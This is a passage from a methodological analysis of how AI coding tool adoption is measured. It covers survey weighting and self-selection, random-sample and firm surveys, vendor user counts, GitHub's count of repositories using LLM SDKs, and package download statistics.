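In the fifth step, let *wᵢ* be the weight of respondent *i*, and let *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if that person has trait *j* (for example, uses Python) and 0 otherwise. If *tⱼ* is the target share for the trait, the weights must satisfy Σ*wᵢxᵢⱼ* = *tⱼ*Σ*wᵢ* for every trait. Many sets of weights can meet this condition, and JetBrains picks the one with the smallest variance. Uneven weights make a survey less precise because a few people then have a large effect on the result. The standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σ*wᵢ*)² / Σ*wᵢ*². If half of 100 respondents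 have a weight of 3 and the other half a weight of 1, the result is about as precise as one from 80 people with equal weights.

Most of the weighting targets come from the survey itself. JetBrains estimated the number of developers in each region, but the shares for languages and product use come from people who answered an advert or a friend's invitation. Weighting makes the company's followers resemble these respondents, who may differ from developers in general. The factor of 0.9 is a judgement. If JetBrains users made up 40% of the sample, it would lower their share to 36%, whether or not that was the right amount. JetBrains acknowledges that some bias probably remains.

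JetBrains weighted its January 2026 poll by raking, which adjusts respondents' weights to match a benchmark on one trait at a time and repeats the cycle until all the traits match. It raked by region, coding experience and familiarity with its products, using the 2025 survey as the benchmark, so any error in those parts of the 2025 survey carried over into the poll. For the 2026 annual survey, JetBrains balanced region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products.

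### Why weighting cannot remove self-selection

Weighting works well when the sample is unbalanced in a trait the researchers have measured. Suppose half of all developers live in a region where 80% use AI daily and the other half live in a region where 40% do, so the true share is 60%. If three quarters of the respondents come from the first region, the unweighted result is 70%, and weighting by region corrects it to 60%.

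A survey can sample the right number of people from every region and still overstate daily AI use if daily users in every region are more likely to respond. For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 employed Java programmers in Germany who use JetBrains products use AI daily. If 10% of the daily users respond and 5% of the others do, the survey receives 60 responses from daily users and 20 from everyone else. It would report that 75% use AI daily, when the true share is 60%.

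Weighting by region, job status, language and product use cannot correct this error. All 80 respondents share these traits, so the 20 non-daily users get the same weight as the other 60, and the group's figure stays at 75% whatever that weight is. If the same thing happens in every other group, the final figure for all developers is also 75%. Researchers could correct the error by weighting on AI use, but they would first need to know the true share of AI users, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

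If the true share is *p* and users are *k* times as likely to respond as non-users, the survey's figure will be *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). Nobody knows *k* for any of these surveys, so the following examples assume values for it. If daily agent users were twice as likely as others to answer the 2026 JetBrains survey, its 68% would correspond to a true share of about 52%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because people who are happy with their tools see no need to answer questions about them, the true share would be about 81%.

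Developers who took part in State of Web Dev AI knew the survey was about AI. Sonar (2026) says it asked its own user community, along with other developers, for their "honest experiences with AI coding tools". Both invitations could attract enthusiasts as well as people with complaints.

JetBrains tried to avoid this problem in January 2026. It recruited mainly through Instagram adverts, and through the platform Zhihu in China, and described the poll as a survey about the tools developers use for work. Neither the adverts nor the description mentioned AI. Leaving AI out was probably the best protection any of these surveys had, because it took effect before people decided whether to respond. The protection was still incomplete, since people who enjoy answering questions about tools may also be quicker to try new ones. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2026* (2026), the company's blog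 post inviting people to that year's annual survey, did mention AI coding tools in passing, calling them "part of everyday development".

### When a biased survey can still show a trend

The bias may matter less for changes over time. If AI users are always twice as likely to respond, every year's figure is too high, but a rise in the figures still reflects a rise in use. The formula supports this, with one complication.

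| True share | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported share if users are twice as likely to respond | 18% | 33% | 57% | 75% | 89% | 95% |

The reported share rises and falls with the true share, but by a different amount. When true use rises from 10% to 20%, the reported share rises by 15 points, but when true use rises from 80% to 90%, it rises by only 6. A constant bias therefore makes growth look faster than it is at first and slower later.

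Comparing odds avoids this distortion. The odds are the share of people who use a tool divided by the share who don't, and self-selection multiplies them by *k*. Dividing the later survey's odds by the earlier survey's cancels *k* if it is the same in both. The resulting ratio is also the factor by which *k* would have to change to produce the apparent rise without any real growth in use.

JetBrains found that Claude Code use at work rose from roughly 3% in April to June 2025 to 12% in September, 18% in January 2026 and 39% in May to July. If real use had not grown after January, the response rate of Claude Code users relative to other developers would have to have risen by a factor of 2.9, which is the increase in the odds from 0.18 / 0.82 to 0.39 / 0.61. For the whole rise since spring 2025, the factor would be about 21. No plausible change in recruitment could have an effect that large,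 so the growth is real even if each figure is several points off.

The rise in regular use of any AI tool, from 85% in the 2025 survey to 90% in January 2026, is much less certain. It could appear without any change in actual use if the response rate of regular users, relative to that of other developers, grew by a factor of 1.6. Some of the rise could also come from a difference in who was surveyed. The 2025 sample included students and unemployed developers, while the January poll covered only professional developers and their use of AI at work.

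A survey's trend is unreliable if its response bias changes between surveys. If true daily use stayed at 60% but daily users went from being as likely as other developers to respond to being twice as likely, the reported share would rise from 60% to 75%. If true use instead rose from 60% to 75% while daily users went from being twice as likely to respond to equally likely, the survey would report 75% both times and would not show the increase.

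Several things could change the bias this way. JetBrains recruited through more than a dozen channels for its 2025 survey but mainly through Instagram for the January 2026 poll. It offered the first in ten languages and the second in eight, without Russian and Turkish. Also, once most programmers use AI, those who don't may feel that a survey about coding tools is no longer meant for them and close the page.

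Even if surveys recruit developers the same way each year, the same answer can mean different things in different years. A developer who has used Copilot every day since 2022 might have answered no to a question about agents in 2025 and yes in 2026, after noticing the word "agent" in Copilot's menu, without working any differently.

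## Random-sample surveys and usage records

Stack Overflow, JetBrains and the other organisations that run opt-in surveys don't know how many AI users ignored their invitations, so they can't correct for the missing responses. Researchers can check the surveys' figures by choosing respondents themselves, ideally at random, or by looking at records of how many people use the tools.

### Surveys of workers

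In a random sample, chance determines who is invited, so a developer who loves AI is no more likely to be invited than one who refuses to use it. People can still decline, but AI users have less reason to take part in a general survey about work than in one about coding tools.

The polling company Gallup comes close to this design. It recruits a standing panel by random sampling, surveys the members who have jobs, and weights their answers to match the US population by age, education and other traits. One round in February 2026 reached 23,717 employees (Gallup, 2026). Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that by August 2026, 16% of all employees used AI daily in their role, as did 44% of those in the technology industry. TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years* gives an earlier Gallup figure of nearly a third for technology workers.

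Gallup's 44% is lower than the 68% of developers who told JetBrains in mid-2026 that they used coding agents daily, but it also covers the technology industry's salespeople, accountants and recruiters. If half of the industry's employees are programmers and the other half use AI daily at the national rate of 16%, then 72% of the programmers must use it daily to produce an average of 44% (0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.16). If the other half use AI as often as people in finance, 29% of whom do so daily, the programmers' share is 59%. Because the assumption that half are programmers is a guess, Gallup's result neither confirms nor refutes JetBrains' figure.

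The technology group is also much smaller than the full sample. If it made up 5% of a round the size of February's, it would contain about 1,190 people, and the 44% estimate could be off by about three points in either direction from sampling error alone.

Gallup also asks what people use AI for. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 52% of employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, and that 16% of those users used it to help with coding. That is about 8% of all employees. Many of them are presumably analysts, scientists or office workers who would not answer a survey for developers.

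The Real-Time Population Survey reports results by occupation, while Gallup's figures are by industry. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the survey does not use a random sample. The survey company Qualtrics recruits people online to a panel of about 15 million members and pays them for each survey they complete. It targets invitations so that respondents resemble US adults aged 18 to 64 in sex, age, education, income and other traits, and the researchers weight the answers to correct any remaining imbalance.

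As with the JetBrains survey, weighting can't remove self-selection, but people don't join a general survey panel because they care about programming tools. The results also closely match government surveys on working hours, earnings and working from home, none of which the sampling targeted. For ChatGPT use, they match a survey that drew home addresses at random. These checks cover the whole population, so they can't rule out a bias among programmers.

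The survey asks employed people, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" It first defines generative AI as a technology that creates "text, images, audio, or video" and names ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. Neither the definition nor the examples mention code, so a programmer who uses AI only for suggestions in a code editor might answer no. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound, because people may not notice AI built into other software.

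In four rounds from August 2025 to May 2026, which had 13,920 employed respondents in total, 78.8% of software developers and 81.2% of computer programmers said yes. The official US classification treats these as separate occupations. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, also publish a quarterly series for all computer and mathematical occupations, a wider group that includes network administrators and security analysts.

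| Survey round | Share who use generative AI for their job |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | 54.3% |
| November 2024 | 53.0% |
| February 2025 | 54.7% |
| May 2025 | 64.4% |
| August 2025 | 71.1% |
| November 2025 | 72.9% |
| February 2026 | 71.9% |
| May 2026 | 77.6% |

Most of the increase came between February and August 2025, when coding agents became common products. The survey doesn't show whether agents caused it.

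Few respondents work in computer occupations. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) counts 544 across the first two rounds, or about 270 per round. A random sample of 270 would have a margin of error of about five points, so the rise from 72% to 78% in the latest quarter could be chance, but the rise since 2024 is too large to be chance.

These results agree fairly well with the opt-in surveys on how many developers use AI at all. The 78.8% for software developers is close to Stack Overflow's 79% in 2025 and 83% in 2026. JetBrains' 90% for January 2026 is higher. If self-selection alone had turned 78.8% into 90%, regular AI users would have been about 2.4 times as likely as other developers to answer JetBrains' poll. The actual ratio is probably smaller, because the two surveys also differ in their questions and the countries they cover.

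Daily use is harder to check. Of the 544 people surveyed in late 2024, 54.7% had used AI at work, 46.3% had used it in the previous week and only 14.6% used it daily. The survey was done before agents became common, so its results can't be used to check the daily figures that Stack Overflow and JetBrains reported for 2025 and 2026.

Using AI at work also doesn't always mean using it to write software. The survey shows each person up to ten tasks typical of their occupation and asks which they perform and which of those they regularly use AI for. Among people who design computer systems or applications at work, 51.9% used AI for that task. Some of the others may use it only to write reports or read documentation.

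### Surveys of businesses

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. One person answers for the whole firm, so the results don't include a count of programmers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, describes a sample of 1.2 million businesses, split into groups of 200,000. Each round in late 2025 brought in about 20,000 responses, roughly one for every ten firms asked, so the results depend on which firms choose to reply.

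The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of all firms used AI in the survey round that ended on 3 May 2026. The share was 39.7% in the information sector. This is not the share for software companies, because the sector includes broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software publishers, and it excludes computer services firms, which belong to professional services.

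Until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in any business function, including simple tasks such as drafting emails, so the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Allen's growth figures imply that about 10% of firms used AI in September 2025 under the old wording, compared with 18% in December under the new one. Much of that increase must come from the change in wording, since the old series had grown by only about four percentage points in the previous year.

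### Why firm and worker shares differ

Fewer than one in five firms use AI, but nearly half of workers do. Both figures can be right because a large firm counts as only one firm but can employ many of the workers who use AI. For example, in an economy with ten firms and 1,000 workers, one firm might employ 910 people and the other nine ten each. If 450 people in the large firm and all ten in one small firm use AI, and nobody else does, then 20% of firms and 46% of workers use it.

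| What the figure measures | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI | 920 of 1,000 | 92% |
| Workers who use AI themselves | 460 of 1,000 | 46% |

The share of firms using AI can also be higher than the share of workers using it. If all nine small firms used AI and the large one did not, 90% of firms would use it but at most 9% of workers would.

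The US economy is similarly lopsided. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only 27% of workers, while those with at least 250 make up 0.9% and employ 56%. For late 2025 Allen compares three figures:

- 18% of firms used AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey.
- 41% of workers used generative AI for their job, according to the Real-Time Population Survey.
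- 78% of workers were at firms that used AI, according to a survey of business executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta.

Firm size explains only part of the gap between 18% and 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the Census Bureau's survey responses from the same winter by each firm's number of employees, which raises the share from 18% to 32%. A rough calculation for May 2026 gives a similar result. AI use was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees, which employ about 56% of workers, and 32% among firms with 100 to 249, which employ about 10%. If the rate in smaller firms was 20%, the weighted share is about 31% (0.56 × 37 + 0.10 × 32 + 0.34 × 20).

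The remaining 46 points between 32% and 78% must come from something other than size. Allen suggests that the surveys may differ because firms think the Census Bureau is asking only about substantial use, or because senior leaders feel pressure to say that their company has adopted AI. About one in ten of the Census Bureau's respondents also said they did not know.

The 32% is lower than the 41% of workers who say they use AI for their job. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that at least 9% of workers use AI at workplaces that the Census Bureau doesn't count as using it. Some of these may be public employees, whom a business survey leaves out. Others may use AI without their employer's knowledge, such as a programmer who pastes error messages into a personal ChatGPT account.

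Firm surveys can still show which industries use AI more. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared a 2024 survey of European workers with the share of enterprises using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. The correlation was 0.86, out of a maximum of 1. Industries where more firms report using AI tend to be those where more workers do. But a correlation doesn't depend on the levels of the two measures, so it can't be used to convert a share of firms into a share of developers.

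### Registered, monthly and daily users

Companies that make AI coding tools can measure use from their server records instead of asking people, but the counts they publish can mean different things. A registered user has an account, whether or not they still use it. A monthly active user has used the product at least once in the past month, and a daily active user has used it on a given day. Each company also decides what counts as use, which could be anything from opening the program to accepting a suggestion.

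Suppose 1,000 people have signed up for a tool, and 400 of them use it in June, on an average of nine days each. The tool then averages 120 daily active users that month (400 × 9 / 30). The company could truthfully announce 1,000, 400 or 120 users.

GitHub and Microsoft have published several counts for Copilot.

| Date | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 15 million | All-time users |
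| July 2025 | 20 million | All-time users |
| January 2026 | 4.7 million | Paid subscribers |
| July 2026 | 50 million | "Users", with no definition |

According to TMTPOST's *GitHub Copilot Surpasses 20 Million All-Time Users* (2025), a GitHub spokesperson confirmed that the July 2025 figure included everyone who had ever tried Copilot. The company did not disclose how many were still active each month or day.

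On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that Copilot had 50 million users and GitHub had 225 million. The ratio of the two, 22%, is not a reliable adoption rate. If the 50 million is an all-time total, it includes people who no longer use Copilot. The 225 million may also include abandoned accounts, and many GitHub users are not professional developers.

Paid subscriptions are better evidence of continuing demand, because somebody has to keep paying for them. In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported over 4.7 million paid Copilot subscriptions, up 75% from a year earlier. That was less than a quarter of the 20 million people who had tried Copilot by July 2025. The count leaves out users of the free version, but it may include employees who never use the licence their company bought them.

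Microsoft also reports monthly active users, but the figure covers too many products to show how many people use GitHub Copilot. Directions on Microsoft (2025) notes that the 150 million monthly active users in October 2025 were for the company's whole "family of Copilots and agents", including an office assistant and a security product. Even if all 20 million people who had tried GitHub Copilot by July were still active, they would make up only 13% of that total.

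### Usage records beside people's own accounts

An employer can see how many of its staff use a tool it provides. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (2025) describes a national laboratory with its own AI tool, Argo. Fewer than 10% of employees used it each month during the study, although the number was growing. In surveys, more employees said they had tried outside products such as ChatGPT.

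Both results can be right. On their own, Argo's usage figures would underestimate AI use because they leave out people who preferred another tool. The survey results could overestimate regular use because they include people who tried ChatGPT once and stopped. The 10% covers science and operations staff, not programmers in particular, and dates from before coding agents became common, so adoption among developers could be much higher.

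Bick and colleagues compare their survey with chat records from three AI companies. The task "Design computer or information systems or applications" accounts for 16.7% of use in Anthropic's data, 0.5% in OpenAI's and 0.1% in Microsoft's. In the survey, it accounts for 2.0% of the uses that workers reported.

Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. The survey counts a worker once for each task they use AI for, however often they use it, while a programmer who starts 50 chats in a day adds 50 to the chat records. The companies also have different customers. *Who Uses AI?* divides each occupation's share of a platform's use by its share of the workforce, and the result is above ten for several computer occupations. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the software that sorts the chats. It usually has no information about the user's job, so it tends to put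 chats from many occupations under a few general headings.

Chat records also exclude people who don't use the product, so researchers can't use them to calculate the share of developers who use AI. Neither comparison tests whether developers describe their own use accurately. That would require asking developers how often they use AI and checking each answer against the same person's logs, ideally for every tool they use.

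## Public repositories that depend on an LLM SDK

Surveys and usage records describe the people who use AI coding tools. To measure how much software calls a language model when it runs, researchers search public code for programs that depend on an LLM SDK. The best-known count comes from *Octoverse* (2025), GitHub's annual report on activity on its site, which found more than 1.1 million public repositories using an LLM SDK in August 2025.

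### How to detect a dependency

A search of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose a list of packages, such as "openai" for Python and its equivalents in other languages.
2. Look for those packages in every repository, either in the manifest and lock files or in the code.
3. Remove forks, which are copies of a repository that other users make under their own accounts, and any other copies.
4. Count each remaining repository once, however many of the packages it uses.

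A small Python website might have this manifest, in a file named requirements.txt:

```
flask==3.0.3
openai==1.51.0
pandas==2.2.3
```

Flask runs the website, pandas handles tables of data and openai connects the program to a language model. Listing a package only makes it available, and the program still has to import it, usually at the top of a code file:

```
from openai import OpenAI
```

Manifests are quick to search because each repository has only a few and they follow a standard format. Searching for imports requires opening every code file, but a match shows that the program at least loads the package. It also requires a separate list of names, because a package's import name can differ from its name in the manifest. Google's "google-genai", for example, is imported in Python with "from google import genai". A plain text search for "openai" would also match comments and web addresses,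 so a more careful search parses the code, using its grammar to find the import statements.

The choice between manifests and imports matters most for Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix code, text and results. Many have no manifest because the author installs packages with a command inside the notebook, so a search that reads only manifests could miss them. GitHub counted 402,643 notebook projects among the AI-related repositories created in the year to August 2025, roughly a third of those repositories.

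Copied repositories are hard to exclude completely. GitHub labels forks, so a researcher can filter them out, though this also removes some serious projects that began as forks. GitHub doesn't label a repository as a fork if somebody downloaded it and uploaded it again. If 500 students each upload their solution to the same chatbot exercise, the search finds 500 projects. Comparing files would catch the identical ones but not those where a student had changed a few lines.

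### Where the search goes wrong

Some repositories match the search although they never call a model, and others call one without matching.

| Situation | Calls a model? | Manifest search | Import search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package listed but never used | No | Counts it | Leaves it out |
| Tutorial or course exercise | Yes, briefly | Counts it | Counts it |
| Notebook without a manifest | Yes | Misses it | Counts it |
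| Another package brings in the SDK | Sometimes | Counts it if there is a lock file | Misses it |
| Direct web request without an SDK | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |
| SDK used to reach another company's model | Yes | Counts it under the wrong company | Counts it under the wrong company |
| SDK missing from the researcher's list | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |
| Private repository | Yes | Misses it | Misses it |

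Unused packages are common because developers don't have to remove them. A developer might try a model, delete the code and forget the line in the manifest. Starter templates also often list packages that a new project might not need. Whether to count tutorials is more a question of definition than of error. The program does call a model, though perhaps only a few times, so a researcher studying what people are learning would include it, while one counting AI products would not.

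Indirect dependencies can make the count too low or too high. LangChain, a popular framework for building LLM applications, has a separate package for OpenAI's models, "langchain-openai", which requires "openai". A project's manifest may list only the LangChain package, so "openai" appears only in the lock file, if the project has one. But a data tool might require "openai" for an optional feature, and then every project that uses the tool appears to depend on an LLM.

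An SDK mostly saves typing. A developer can send a model the same question without one, as an ordinary web request made with a general-purpose library. Many unrelated projects use the same library, so finding these programs means searching the code for the web addresses of model providers.

Several companies, including the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, also accept requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can reach their models with the "openai" package by changing the address it contacts. This hardly affects the total number of projects that use an LLM, but it makes package counts a poor guide to each company's market share, because a project that lists "openai" may never have sent OpenAI a request.

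Missed repositories and false matches partly cancel out. Let *C* be the number of repositories the search finds, *p* the share of them that actually call a model, and *r* the share of all repositories that call a model that the search finds. The true number is *C* × *p* / *r*. If 80% of the matches called a model and the search found 60% of all repositories that do, a count of 1.13 million would correspond to about 1.5 million repositories. If the two percentages were swapped, the true number would be about 850,000.

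A researcher can estimate *p* by reading a random sample of the matches. With 400 repositories, the estimate would be accurate to within about four percentage points. Estimating *r* is much harder because projects with an LLM SDK are rare. A random sample of 10,000 public repositories would contain only about 29 of the kind that GitHub counted, too few to estimate the share that a search misses.

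Because these repositories are rare, even a low error rate can also inflate the count substantially. A search that wrongly matched one in every thousand of the other public repositories on GitHub would add about 394,000 false matches, more than a third of GitHub's figure.

Growth rates are more reliable than totals as long as *p* and *r* stay the same, but *r* falls over time if the package list isn't updated. Suppose a search found 80% of real cases one year and only 60% the next because developers had moved to new SDKs. Measured growth of 178% would then mean real growth of about 271%.

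GitHub had to correct another count in the same report, that of projects using Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates to outdated or insecure packages. It first counted only repositories with a Dependabot configuration file and found 846,000, up 137% in a year. It later added projects that had switched the tool on in their settings, which more than tripled the count to 2.67 million and lowered the growth to 24%. GitHub has no comparable setting that would show how many LLM projects a search has missed.

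### What GitHub counted

GitHub's report gives a more exact figure of "1.13M+" public repositories, 693,867 of which were created between September 2024 and August 2025.

GitHub defines LLM SDKs as official libraries and tools from companies that provide models. To choose which SDKs to count, it "referenced models offered via GitHub Models", its own service for trying and calling language models. It says the SDKs included those from DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral, Phi, OpenAI, Cohere, Llama and AI21.

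Neither Anthropic nor Google is on that list, although GitHub's definition gives Anthropic as an example of a provider. GitHub may have counted others, since it used the word "included". If the list is complete, the 1.13 million would not include a chatbot built only on Claude or Gemini.

Two of the names, Microsoft's Phi and Meta's Llama, are families of models that anyone can download and run with general-purpose software. GitHub doesn't say which packages it counted as evidence of their use. Its definition also appears to exclude tools such as Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer and was one of the ten open source projects with the most contributors that year.

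GitHub's description of the search is also vague. In different places, it says the repositories "use", "import" or "depend on" an SDK, and its notes mention both imports and dependencies. It says it filters out bots where it can identify them, but it doesn't mention filtering out forks, copies or unused packages. The description isn't detailed enough for an outside researcher to repeat the count, and one who tried would probably get a different number.

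GitHub presents the 1.1 million repositories as evidence that "Generative AI is now standard in development", although that figure doesn't count projects written with AI. GitHub also reports in the same passage that about 80% of its new users try Copilot in their first week. This is a more direct measure of AI tool use, though some of those users may not keep using Copilot.

The same report also gives a figure of 4.3 million "AI-related repositories". This includes anything labelled with topics such as "AI" or "ML" (machine learning), even if it has nothing to do with language models, such as a program that recognises handwriting. At most about a quarter of these repositories use an LLM SDK.

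### What grew by 178%

GitHub reports growth of 178% from August 2024 to August 2025, which means the later figure is 2.78 times the earlier one. Elsewhere the percentage seems to refer to the total number of repositories, but the summary puts it directly after the number of new repositories, so readers could take it as the growth in new projects.

| What grew by 178% | Calculation | Earlier figure |
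|---|---|---|
| All repositories with an LLM SDK | 1,130,000 / 2.78 | About 406,000 in August 2024 |
| Repositories created within a year | 693,867 / 2.78 | About 250,000 in the year to August 2024 |

GitHub's figure is better read as a total. One of its tables describes the 178% as the "increase in projects that import an LLM SDK", and its notes use SDK repositories as their example of a stock. GitHub also gives "2024's total" as about 400,000, close to the 406,000 in the table above.

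That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because subtracting the 693,867 new repositories from 1.13 million leaves about 436,000 older ones, which someone could also round to 400,000. If the 178% referred to new repositories, and all of the older ones already used an SDK in August 2024, the total would have grown by 159%. So the choice of reading affects the number of new projects more than the overall trend.

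GitHub writes that the 693,000 new repositories were "sharply outpacing 2024's total (~400,000)". If 400,000 is the number that existed in August 2024, GitHub is comparing one year's additions with the total accumulated by then. The statement is true and the growth is impressive, but the comparison doesn't show how many repositories people created in the previous year.

The two totals also give a rough idea of where the growth came from. If about 406,000 repositories used an LLM SDK in August 2024, and about 436,000 repositories created before September 2024 used one a year later, then the number of older projects using one rose by about 30,000. New projects would account for the other 96% of the increase. The estimate of 30,000 is uncertain because it is a small difference between two large, rounded numbers, and it assumes that GitHub measured both totals in the same way. Even if the true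 figure were three times as high, most of the growth would still have come from new projects.

The longer history fits the release dates of the models. GitHub's chart of the cumulative count begins near zero in 2021, and the company says the steep rise began in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. GitHub adds that "every week, on average, we are still seeing new all-time highs". If this refers to the cumulative count, it is little evidence of growing interest in LLMs, because such a count reaches a new high whenever a week's additions exceed its losses, even if interest is fading.

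### Fast growth and a small share

In August 2025, 1.13 million of GitHub's 395 million public repositories used an LLM SDK. That was about 0.3%, up from about 0.12% a year earlier.

A technology that starts near zero can grow very quickly for years and still account for a small share of the repositories on GitHub. If the number of SDK repositories kept growing by 178% a year and the number of public repositories by 20%, the share would reach about 0.7% after one more year and half after about six years, though few things grow at 178% a year for that long.

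The 0.3% also depends heavily on which repositories are counted. Public repositories include empty projects, old homework, collections of notes and experiments abandoned a decade ago, before anyone could have added an LLM. The share is much higher when the comparison covers only the year from September 2024.

| Repositories with an LLM SDK | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1.13 million, all ages | 395 million public repositories | 0.3% |
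| 693,867 created within the year | At least 65 million new public repositories | At most 1.1% |
| 693,867 created within the year | About 38 million new repositories with a main programming language | 1.8% |
| 693,867 created within the year | 24 million new repositories in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript | At most 2.9% |

The second row uses the increase in public repositories because GitHub doesn't directly report how many were created. GitHub gives two figures for that increase, 65 million and 72 million, and the larger one would lower the share to about 1%. The 38 million in the third row is an estimate based on GitHub's report that nearly 80% of new repositories used one of six languages, which together account for 30.7 million. The remaining 27 million or more may contain only text or no files, or GitHub may have excluded them as inactive. The last row is a maximum because some of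 the 693,867 projects use other languages.

Perhaps one new coding project in 50 used an LLM SDK from GitHub's list, compared with about one in 760 public repositories that were more than a year old. That is a large change in what people build, and most of it doesn't show in the overall figure of 0.3%.

The share of active projects that depend on an LLM SDK is very likely higher than the overall 0.3%, because SDK repositories tend to be newer and so are more likely to have recent commits. About 61% of them were less than a year old, compared with roughly 17% of all public repositories. The share among active projects equals the overall share multiplied by the proportion of SDK repositories that are active and divided by the proportion of all repositories that are active. Hypothetically, if 50% of SDK repositories and 10% of all public repositories had received a commit in the past year, the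 share would be 0.3% × 50 / 10, or about 1.5%.

### How many are more than experiments

Most of the 1.13 million repositories seem to be small. GitHub says they had more than 1.05 million contributors, slightly fewer than one per repository, so many must be the work of a single person, and some people must have several. They received 1.75 million commits a month, or about one and a half per repository. Since a few busy repositories receive hundreds a month, a typical one probably received none.

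Academic researchers usually exclude small projects from the repositories they study. Robbes and colleagues, for example, required at least 100 commits. At one and a half commits a month, a project would take more than five years to reach 100. Only a small part of GitHub's 1.13 million SDK repositories could pass such a filter, but averages aren't enough to calculate how many. GitHub also reports a much higher figure, 6 million monthly "commits/contributions" for AI projects in August 2025. Contributions can include comments and reviews, and AI projects may be a wider group than SDK repositories. Even if all 6 million had been commits to SDK repositories, the average repository would have needed about a year and a half to reach 100 at that rate.

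Filtering by stars or commits can also exclude useful software. A program that a hospital uses every day may have no stars, while a clever demonstration has thousands. A minimum number of commits excludes small tools that work well and rarely need changes. The filtered count is better for estimating how many substantial open source projects depend on LLMs, and the unfiltered count is better for estimating how many people have tried building on an LLM.

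Countries can rank differently by number of repositories than by number of contributions. According to GitHub, India had the most generative AI repositories, with 405,000 against 342,000 for the United States, but the United States made 12.8 million contributions to such projects and India about 5 million. That is about 37 contributions per repository in the United States and 12 in India, which suggests that India had more small or early projects.

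Activity can also show whether interest is still growing, which a cumulative count can't. GitHub's report states both that 111% more people contributed to generative AI projects in August 2025 than a year earlier and that 3% fewer did. About 200,000 people contributed that month, so a 3% fall would mean that about 206,000 had contributed in August 2024. But GitHub puts the monthly average for January to August 2024 at about 84,000, so the 111% increase is much more plausible.

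The largest gap in this count is private repositories, which received 81.5% of contributions on GitHub in the year to August 2025. If GitHub's 235 million private repositories used LLM SDKs at the same rate as public ones, they would add about 670,000 projects to the count. Nobody outside GitHub can check the real rate. It could be higher, because companies have money to pay for model use and products to add it to, or lower, because hobbyists and students share their experiments publicly.

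### After August 2025

GitHub published *Octoverse* (2026) on 28 October 2026. Its title refers to commits, pushes and building with agents, and news coverage has concentrated on the same subjects. Neither *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) nor *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives a new count of repositories that depend on an LLM SDK. GitHub may still publish one, but the figure that people still quote, 1.13 million, is as of August 2025.

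*一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 新智元, puts the total number of repositories on GitHub at one billion, up from 630 million in 2025. If 63% of them are public, as in 2025, there are now about 630 million public repositories. The number that depend on an LLM SDK would need to have reached 1.8 million to keep its share at 0.3%. If it has grown by another 178%, it is now about 3.1 million, or 0.5% of public repositories.

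Growth calculated from a newer SDK count could be misleading if that count is defined differently. The 2025 report covers September to August and mostly public activity. The 2026 report covers October to September, and its activity totals generally include private repositories as well, according to EconoTimes.

Such changes can greatly affect commit counts. GitHub reported 986 million commits for 2025, while Rojas gives 12.9 billion for 2025 and 34.3 billion for 2026. Comparing Rojas's 2026 figure with GitHub's 2025 figure would suggest that commits grew 35-fold, but Rojas's own two figures give an increase of less than threefold. Private repositories explain only part of the difference between the two 2025 figures. If commits were split between public and private projects in the same proportion as other contributions, including private ones would raise GitHub's figure to about 5.3 billion,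 still far below 12.9 billion.

### Package downloads

Downloads are another way to measure how much developers use an LLM SDK. Python packages come mainly from a public website, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript and TypeScript packages from a similar site, npm. Both record how often each package is downloaded. These records have a clear advantage over a search of public repositories because they include private projects.

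But one person or project can download an SDK many times. Many teams use continuous integration, a service that builds and tests a program automatically after each change. It often starts with an empty machine and installs every package again. Suppose five developers work on one chatbot, push a total of 40 changes a day, and test each change with three versions of Python. The tests could download the SDK 120 times a day, or 3,600 times in a 30-day month. If each developer also installed it once on a laptop, those installs would make up 5 of the month's 3,605 downloads.

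Growth in automated testing can therefore look like growth in the use of LLMs. According to 新智元, GitHub's automation service ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, more than four times as often as a year earlier. If each run downloaded as many packages as before, downloads from these runs would have more than quadrupled even if nobody had started a new project. Coding agents make this distortion worse because they push changes far more often than people do.

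Other habits make download counts understate use. Build services and laptops often reuse a saved copy of a package. A large company may download a package once to an internal server, from which thousands of employees install it. A developer may also bundle a program with its packages and copy the bundle to a thousand machines without adding to the public count. Indirect dependencies, however, raise the count, since installing "langchain-openai" normally downloads "openai" too.

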